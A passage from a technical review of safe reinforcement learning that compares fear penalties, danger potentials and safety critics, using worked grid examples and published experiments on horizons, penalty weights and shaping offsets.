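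Srinivasan and colleagues changed the tolerated risk instead of the horizon, in a task where a simulated spider with noisy movements can walk between two pits of lava or go around them. With a failure limit of 0.2 the spider went between the pits, and with a limit of 0.05 it went around them, consistently over several trials. A stricter limit can act like a larger λ here because the critic already gives the two routes different scores. If the critic had also scored the safe route as risky, as in the last row of the cliff table, a stricter limit could have ruled out that route too.

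### The effect on the optimum and on learning

A fear horizon can be too short in two ways. In the cliff example with k = 3, the penalty doesn't change the optimal policy, so even a perfectly trained agent would walk near the edge. In other tasks, the optimal policy is already safe, but the agent fails to learn it because the penalty comes too late.

In the Cart-Pole experiments of Lipton and colleagues, the short fear horizon they first tried sometimes warned the agent too late. On some runs the agent survived for millions of steps, while on others it kept dropping the pole. On the bad runs, the fear model's scores were above zero for exactly the last five moves before each catastrophe, when the agent could no longer save the pole. They therefore used a fear horizon of k = 20 for Cart-Pole, but kept k = 5 in Adventure Seeker, where the agent can escape by turning back a few steps from the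 edge.

The difference can't come from the optimal policy, because a perfect Cart-Pole policy has no danger exposure at either horizon if F is accurate. With k = 5, the agent is penalized only in states where every action leads to failure, so the penalty there doesn't help it choose an action. To be useful, the penalty has to propagate back through the network's Q-values to the last state where a different push would have saved the pole. An ordinary Q-network has to propagate the reward lost by failing in the same way.

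With k = 20, the agent is penalized in states where it can still recover, and pushing the cart the right way reduces the penalty within a few steps. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the intermediate scores on the better runs, often between 0.1 and 0.5, also gave the Q-network a richer signal by separating mild danger from certain danger. A long horizon tends to produce such scores because a state 15 steps before a fall can look much like one from a long, successful episode, so the fear model is trained on similar states with both labels.

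These observations come from inspecting runs and don't isolate the effect of the horizon. At γ = 0.99, raising k from 5 to 20 with the same λ also makes the penalty for each catastrophe 4.3 times as large. A run with k = 5 and 4.3 times the weight would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one. Increasing the weight alone probably wouldn't be enough, because a larger penalty in states where catastrophe is already unavoidable still comes too late to show the agent what to do.

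The intermediate scores also limit how large λ can be. If the fear model gave a balanced pole an average score of 0.3, the net reward per step would be 1 − 0.3λ. Suppose failing incurs a single penalty of λ, as in the published algorithm, and γ is 0.99. If λ were above about 3.4, the agent would do better to drop the pole immediately than to keep it balanced. A longer horizon usually raises the intermediate scores, so it may require a smaller λ.

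Other experiments show that the danger zone must leave the agent time to react. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) defines danger by a physical margin, such as the distance from a trap or a force within 1 newton of the 20 newtons that would crush an egg. A wider margin led to fewer failures in most tasks, and the paper notes that if the margin is too small, the agent may not notice the risk in time. In *Recovery RL*, when a violation occurred, the critic had usually predicted the danger and the recovery policy was already in control, but it couldn't prevent the violation.

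A long horizon makes F harder to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. Its critic predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps, and a filter adjusts actions that would lower the predicted safety. The critic was trained on flat ground, then tested under stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance of success and return. With 50 steps, performance tended to fall, especially as the pushes grew stronger.

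The paper attributes the decline at 50 steps to noisier labels and overfitting. Whether a robot falls within the next second depends on many later pushes and footsteps that its present state doesn't determine. To limit this noise, training gives an unsafe example less weight the further it is from the fall. The longer-horizon critics also became too cautious on unfamiliar ground, so the filter intervened more often, which reduced returns and sometimes even the success rate. The decline shows that a critic can become less useful as its horizon grows, even with the same robot and definition of failure. It is not evidence about which policy is optimal under a penalty, because the filter changes actions directly and leaves the reward alone.

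*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) found a similar pattern with a method that uses a learned model to work out which actions will keep the agent safe over the next few steps. A horizon of one step gave poor safety in most tasks, because the agent could reach a state with no safe action left. In an obstacle-avoidance task, violations kept falling as the horizon grew. In several others, including a noisy road and a car climbing a hill, very long horizons increased violations because the analysis became imprecise. The paper used five steps for all its tasks but noted that tuning the horizon for each task could give better results.

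Thomas and colleagues face this trade-off in their own algorithm, which trains partly on short futures predicted by a learned model. The length of these futures, the horizon H, should exceed the longest delay before an inevitable catastrophe, so that the predicted future includes the catastrophe. But errors accumulate as H grows, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. They tried H = 5 and H = 10, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it throughout.

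That comparison changes the penalty weight as well as the horizon, because the algorithm uses H to calculate its catastrophe penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, increasing H from 5 to 10 raises the total penalty from 5.2 to 10.6. The small improvement could come from the longer horizon, the larger penalty, or both. The safety-critic methods used for comparison had much shorter horizons. Their tuned values of γ_safe were 0.5 or 0.6, and at 0.6 a catastrophe five steps away scores only 0.08.

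A safety critic can also let a method look further ahead for danger without simulating more steps. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two earlier methods. One had to check every possible path in the worst case, which already took a lot of computation at 5 steps, and the other simulated 15 steps in a learned model. The paper's own method uses a critic to estimate the danger beyond the end of each simulated path. This avoids the prediction errors that more simulated steps would add, but the critic's estimate depends on the policies that supplied its training data.

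## How danger terms speed or slow learning

A correct danger potential never changes which policy is optimal, so it is worth adding only if it helps the agent learn. A fear penalty also affects learning, but it can change which policy is optimal as well, and an experiment that reports only final scores can't separate the two effects.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora compared two agents that learn Q-values in a table. One receives potential-based shaping and starts from the values Q(s, a). The other receives no shaping and starts from Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both make the same move from s to s′ with reward r. Each agent then corrects its Q-value by a fraction of its error, which is the gap between the new evidence and the old value:

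Shaped agent: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Unshaped agent: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it comes out of the maximum and the two errors are equal. After any shared history, the two tables therefore still differ by Φ(s) in each state. Both agents have the same gaps between action values, so they behave the same way under any rule that depends only on those gaps. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimated value, doing so but occasionally taking a random action instead, and softmax, which gives actions with higher estimated values a higher probability.

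A danger potential therefore has the same effect as giving hazards low initial values. In the ledge example with F(L) = 1, the agent starts with a value of −λ on the ledge and zero everywhere else. At S it has no initial preference, because both actions there start at zero. After it first steps onto the ledge, the value of that action drops below zero, and the agent prefers the detour. Without the potential, it would more often settle on the ledge first, because the goal reward affects the values at S after two ledge crossings but takes three trips along the detour.

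The pessimism fades with experience. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, so that each visit removes a tenth of the error, and the detour already has its correct value of 8.1. On average, the ledge's value at S passes 8.1 after 45 visits with no potential, 63 visits at λ = 40 and 109 visits at λ = 4,000, so increasing λ a hundredfold less than doubles the number of visits.

Those visits can take many episodes to accumulate, though, because the agent is avoiding the ledge. An agent that prefers the detour but acts at random in one decision out of ten takes the ledge in about 5% of episodes. The 63 visits at λ = 40 then take about 1,260 episodes and cause about three falls. An agent that preferred the ledge throughout would fall about 60 times over the same number of episodes. The potential therefore prevents most of the falls during learning, but not those afterwards.

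Too much pessimism can also stop an agent from finding its goal. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible, the time to find the goal at all can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. When the starting values are too low, whatever the agent tries first turns out better than its estimate, so the agent keeps doing that. High starting values lead the agent to try other actions, because each one it tries turns out worse than estimated.

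When a problem is small enough for a table, Wiewiora suggests setting the starting values directly, without changing the reward. That is hard to do in a neural network, so shaping is more practical there. The equivalence between the two methods is also less exact in a network. Müller and Kudenko point out that training on some states can change the values of states the agent has never visited.

### What a good potential contains

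The most informative potential, the highest return achievable from each state, gives the best action a shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one. How much it helps still depends on the starting values. Müller and Kudenko tried it on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. With all Q-values starting at 1 or at −1, the agent failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, it had to try every action before it trusted the right one, and starting at −1, it often stuck with a poor action that it had happened to try early. A start at zero worked quickly but took a while to stabilise. The best start was just below zero, where the first correct action immediately became the best-looking one. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its argument requires −0.01.)

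A danger estimate contains only part of the information in such a potential. The ledge has a higher achievable return than the first stop on the detour (9.5 against 9), but a danger potential ranks it lowest and so steers the agent away from the task-optimal route at first. The same would happen in Adventure Seeker, where the reward is highest next to the drop. In a large area with no hazards, F is zero everywhere, so it doesn't help the agent find the goal.

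In a task where survival is the whole aim, a danger estimate can contain everything the agent needs. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step until it fails, T steps from now. Its return is

(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step until failure at time T, a safety critic that uses the same discount factor as the return estimates F = E[γᵀ], and the expected return is (1 − F)/(1 − γ). If λ = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, the danger potential −λF equals the expected return minus a constant. If the critic also describes the optimal policy, this is the ideal potential apart from that constant. Cart-Pole is nearly a task of this kind.

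### Scale and offset

The constant does not change which policies are optimal as long as terminal states keep a potential of zero, but it can greatly affect learning. Müller and Kudenko derive the effect on learning from an agent's first update in a new part of the environment. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, an action's value rises when its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀, and an agent that prefers the action with the highest Q-value repeats it. When the shaped reward is below that threshold, the action's value falls and the agent avoids it.

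When value estimates start at zero, the sign of the shaped reward determines whether an action first looks better or worse than untried ones. The shaped reward should therefore be positive when the agent moves to a state with a higher potential or reaches the goal, and negative when it moves to a state with a lower potential or ends the episode in any other way.

A danger potential fails the last condition because it rewards the fall. Adding λ to the potential of every non-terminal state fixes this by giving Φ(s) = λ(1 − F(s)), which measures safety instead of danger. The table compares the two potentials for an agent in a state where F(s) = 0.8, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

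| Next move | Shaping reward with Φ = −F | Shaping reward with Φ = 1 − F |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat to a state with F = 0 | +0.80 | +0.70 |
| Stay at F = 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Fall | +0.80 | −0.20 |

With Φ = −F, an agent with no other experience has as much reason to repeat a fall as a retreat. The penalty for entering the danger zone discourages it from returning, but once inside it gets no information about how to leave. Both versions leave the optimal policy unchanged, so the second is the better choice for an agent whose values start at zero.

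The scale also needs an upper limit. Reaching the goal from a state with potential Φ(s) gives the goal reward minus Φ(s), so Φ(s) must be below the goal reward for the agent's first success to earn a positive reward. In the ledge example, λ must be below 10. At λ = 40, an agent that reached the goal from B would receive 10 − 40 = −30. It would eventually learn that this was still the best ending available, but its first success would make it less likely to repeat the action that reached the goal.

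Müller and Kudenko propose an adjustable offset for tasks where the agent also gets a reward r on every ordinary step. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward for each ordinary step, and they recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. In a grid world with no reward except at the goal, they tried starting values Q₀ of −1, 0 and 1. For each, only the recommended b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

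The offset backfired in some runs when the agent instead received −1 on every step. The recommended b for starting values of zero is then 1, which lowers each non-terminal potential by 20 at γ = 0.95, so ending an episode anywhere brings an extra reward of 20, even if time has run out. Some runs learned the shortest route very quickly, while others kept returning to a place where the time limit had ended an earlier episode.

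Müller and Kudenko's Cart-Pole test comes closest to using a danger potential, because their potential fell as the pole tilted. They trained a deep Q-network with γ = 0.99 and averaged ten runs for each setting. With the offset parameter b at zero or below, the agent learned faster and reached a better policy than it did without shaping. With b above zero, it hardly learned to balance the pole. A b of 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so dropping the pole brings a bonus of about 100. A danger potential also rewards the fall, but it penalizes the agent as the pole starts to tip, which a constant offset does not.

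In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the potential was the car's speed and each step gave a reward of −1. Speed is an imperfect guide, since the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with the recommended b = 1.

A smooth potential can still give the shaping reward for a small step the wrong sign. On a 25-by-25 grid, one step covers 1/48 of the distance between opposite corners. If the potential rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal and γ = 0.95, a step toward the goal earns a negative shaping reward wherever the potential is above 0.4, because discounting takes away more than the step adds. Müller and Kudenko avoid this with a potential that grows exponentially, so that the sign depends only on the size of the step. A potential based on a slowly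 changing danger estimate has the same problem, which a γ closer to 1 also reduces.

### Methods that compare whole episodes

The discussion so far assumes an agent that learns from individual steps. Some methods use only the total score of an episode, and a danger potential gives them nothing to learn from. Without discounting, and with a terminal potential of zero, the added terms telescope to −Φ(s₀), whatever happened during the episode.

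Some language-model training programs sample several responses to the same prompt, score each complete response, and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Shaping adds the same constant to every score and to the average, so it doesn't change the differences between them. A fear penalty can change those differences because its total depends on the response.

The table shows a group of four episodes in the ledge example, without discounting. The danger estimates are F(S) = 0.5 and F(L) = 1, and λ = 1. Each cell gives the score, followed by its difference from the group's average.

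| Episode | Task reward only | With danger potential | With fear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge, reaches the goal | 10 (+2.5) | 10.5 (+2.5) | 9 (+2) |
| Ledge, falls | 0 (−7.5) | 0.5 (−7.5) | −1 (−8) |
| Detour | 10 (+2.5) | 10.5 (+2.5) | 10 (+3) |
| Detour | 10 (+2.5) | 10.5 (+2.5) | 10 (+3) |

The fear penalty makes a successful crossing less attractive than a detour, while the danger potential leaves the differences between the routes' scores unchanged. If the shaping term used a γ below 1 but the scores were added up without discounting, the discount factors would again be mismatched, and danger would become attractive.

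Other methods weight each action by the reward that comes after it. Shaping shifts that reward equally for every action in a state, so it can change how noisy learning is but not its average direction. A potential close to the expected return removes much of the noise, which is why many algorithms already subtract an estimate of the expected return. A danger potential removes noise only to the extent that danger predicts the return.

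### Rare accidents and noisy gradients

Many agents learn by policy gradients. They estimate from sampled episodes how a small change in the policy would affect the return, then change the policy in the direction that raises the return. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* shows why a large penalty on a rare accident makes this estimate noisy. If an accident has probability p and carries a penalty of r, the variance of the return is roughly pr². Since r must exceed 1/p for accidents to matter, the variance also exceeds 1/p. The gradient estimate multiplies these returns by a term for each action, so it varies widely too.

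In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million accident with a penalty of ten million, measuring the average loss of 10 with a standard error of 1 takes about 100 million episodes, of which about 100 contain an accident. A larger penalty would not reduce the number of episodes needed, because the relative error depends only on how many accidents the agent has seen. It would also increase the absolute noise in proportion, and this noise obscures the task reward.

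A fear penalty can replace a rare, large penalty with a frequent, small one. In the ledge example, a penalty of 10 for each fall lowers the expected return by 0.45, as does a fear penalty with λ = 9 and F(L) = 0.05. The fall penalty is worth 9 after discounting and applies to one crossing in twenty, so it has a standard deviation of about 2 per crossing. The fear penalty subtracts exactly 0.45 on every crossing, so it adds no noise.

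The saving depends on where F comes from. If the fear model can learn the ledge's risk only by counting falls, it needs as many falls as before to estimate it accurately. It needs fewer if it can generalise from near misses or other ledges. The driving paper instead takes safety out of the learning problem. Its agent learns what the car should try to do, such as overtaking or giving way, and a separate planner with hard safety constraints works out the path.

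### Experiments that vary the penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured how the size of a penalty affects the final policy and the time needed to learn it. Their agent crossed a small grid to a goal while avoiding a square of lava. It earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step. A random action replaced its chosen action a quarter of the time. They varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0 and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes.

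Small penalties led to policies that often ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. This experiment separates the two effects better than most, because the failure rate after training mainly reflects which policy is optimal, while the number of steps to get there reflects the speed of learning. The slowdown is probably due in part to the size of the updates. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single −5 penalty for slipping into lava lowers an action's value by about 0.5, which is half the reward for reaching the goal. The agent then needs many safe passages to learn that the action was reasonable.

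The researchers' own algorithm, which sets the penalty from its value estimates, balanced failures and learning time well. When they made the agent's movements more random, the algorithm set a larger penalty and learned longer, safer routes. Failures still increased, because the agent started next to the lava and could not always avoid slipping in.

They also tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. Any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared a standard policy-gradient method, two methods that limit the expected number of collisions, and the standard method with their learned penalty, using ten runs of each. The first three earned high returns over short episodes that often ended in a collision. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered the return, partly because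 the task rewarded the robot for each bit of progress towards the goal and a careful route makes less progress. The difference in return here is weak evidence about learning speed, since the larger penalty probably also changed which policy was optimal.

Thomas and colleagues counted every safety violation during training, including those that occurred while the agent was exploring. They used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah" that must not land on its head, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forwards, and they ran every algorithm five times per robot. With the catastrophe penalty C set to zero, the agent learned about as fast as their safe version but had more violations. When they fixed C at several values instead of calculating it, a larger C led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward. A designer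 who needs to avoid accidents during training may accept the slower learning even if every version would end with the same policy.

A penalty's effect on return varies greatly from task to task. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares plain Q-learning with Q-learning that includes a fixed penalty for breaking a safety rule. The figures below come from the last 100 episodes of training, averaged over ten runs.

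| Task | Return without penalty | Episodes without a violation | Return with penalty | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | −0.02 | 0% | −22.3 | 97.5% |
| Bridge crossing | 0.30 | 36.8% | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Bridge crossing, second version | 0.99 | 98.6% | 0.41 | 98.5% |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 39.6% | 0.93 | 88.3% |

In media streaming, the agent had to give up a great deal of return to follow the safety rule. In the first bridge task, the penalty raised both safety and return, much as intrinsic fear did in Cart-Pole. In the second, it more than halved the return without improving safety. The penalised runs in that task varied widely. A changed optimum would have affected them all similarly, so the variation suggests that some never learned to cross.

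Goodall and Belardinelli's own method keeps danger out of the task reward. A backup policy learns to minimise the probability of a violation, and it takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action that looks too risky. They also tried potential-based shaping on the backup policy's cost. This is a natural place for it, because that cost is zero until the moment a rule is broken. In the test task, the agent had to keep track of 22 stages of a safety rule, which multiplied the number of states by 22. The shaped cost was

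C + γv(q′) − v(q)

where C is the original cost and v gives a number to each stage q of the rule. The backup policy doesn't discount costs before a violation, so these terms cancel exactly only if γ is 1 in this formula too. At γ = 0.99, each step would leave −0.01v(q′) in the cost. If v is higher at stages closer to a violation, the backup policy would have a slight incentive to linger there.

### Temporary penalties

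A designer may want a fear penalty to guide the agent early in training without changing its final policy. Phasing the penalty in, as Lipton and colleagues do, doesn't achieve this, because the weight stays at its full value after the phase-in and the agent eventually learns the penalised optimum for that weight. The early schedule affects only how the agent reaches that policy.

Fading the penalty out can restore the task-optimal policy. In the ledge example with F(L) = 1, any final weight below 0.45 would be enough. But that threshold depends on the returns and exposures of the competing policies, which the designer usually doesn't know before training. Only a final weight of zero preserves the optimum in every environment, because any positive weight can reverse the order of two policies whose task returns are close enough.

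The agent also needs time to unlearn the penalty after the penalty weight reaches zero. If the penalty is part of the reward, the Q-values still include past penalties at that point, and so does a replay buffer that stores penalised rewards. Each visit to a state removes only part of the past penalty from its Q-values, and an agent that has learned to avoid a state rarely visits it. If the designer lowers the learning rate or exploration on the same schedule as the penalty, the agent may avoid that state permanently.

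Behboudian and colleagues avoid this problem with an algorithm called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns its Q-values from the original reward only. A second value function learns how much advice reward each action leads to, and the agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

where A is the second value function. (The paper stores it with the opposite sign.) The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, where C is a constant that the designer chooses. From then on the agent acts on Q alone, and Q has never contained any advice.

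A fear penalty can serve as the advice. With λ = 1 and F(L) = 1, A is −1 for stepping onto the ledge and 0 for the detour. Once the Q-values are accurate, the agent compares 8.55 − ξ with 8.1 and takes the detour as long as ξ is above 0.45. With C = 100, it switches to the ledge in episode 57. Before then, it has to explore the ledge occasionally to learn that the ledge is worth 8.55.

In Behboudian and colleagues' four-square world, PIES found the optimal policy even when the advice led away from the goal. With helpful advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice on a 20-by-20 grid and in a cart-and-pole task. The researchers chose C by trying several values. In the four-square world, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, since bad advice does less harm the sooner it disappears. A designer who hasn't tested a danger estimate doesn't know whether it is good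 or bad advice, and a poor choice of C can lengthen training, though the agent still reaches the optimal policy.

The schedule also removes protection at a fixed time, whether or not the agent has learned to handle the danger. A danger potential wears off in each state as the agent gains experience there, so the pessimism lasts longest in states the agent has hardly visited. Under both methods, an agent that learns successfully ends up on the ledge. If the designer added the penalty because the task reward leaves out the harm of a fall, fading out the penalty leaves that harm out again, so it should stay at full weight.
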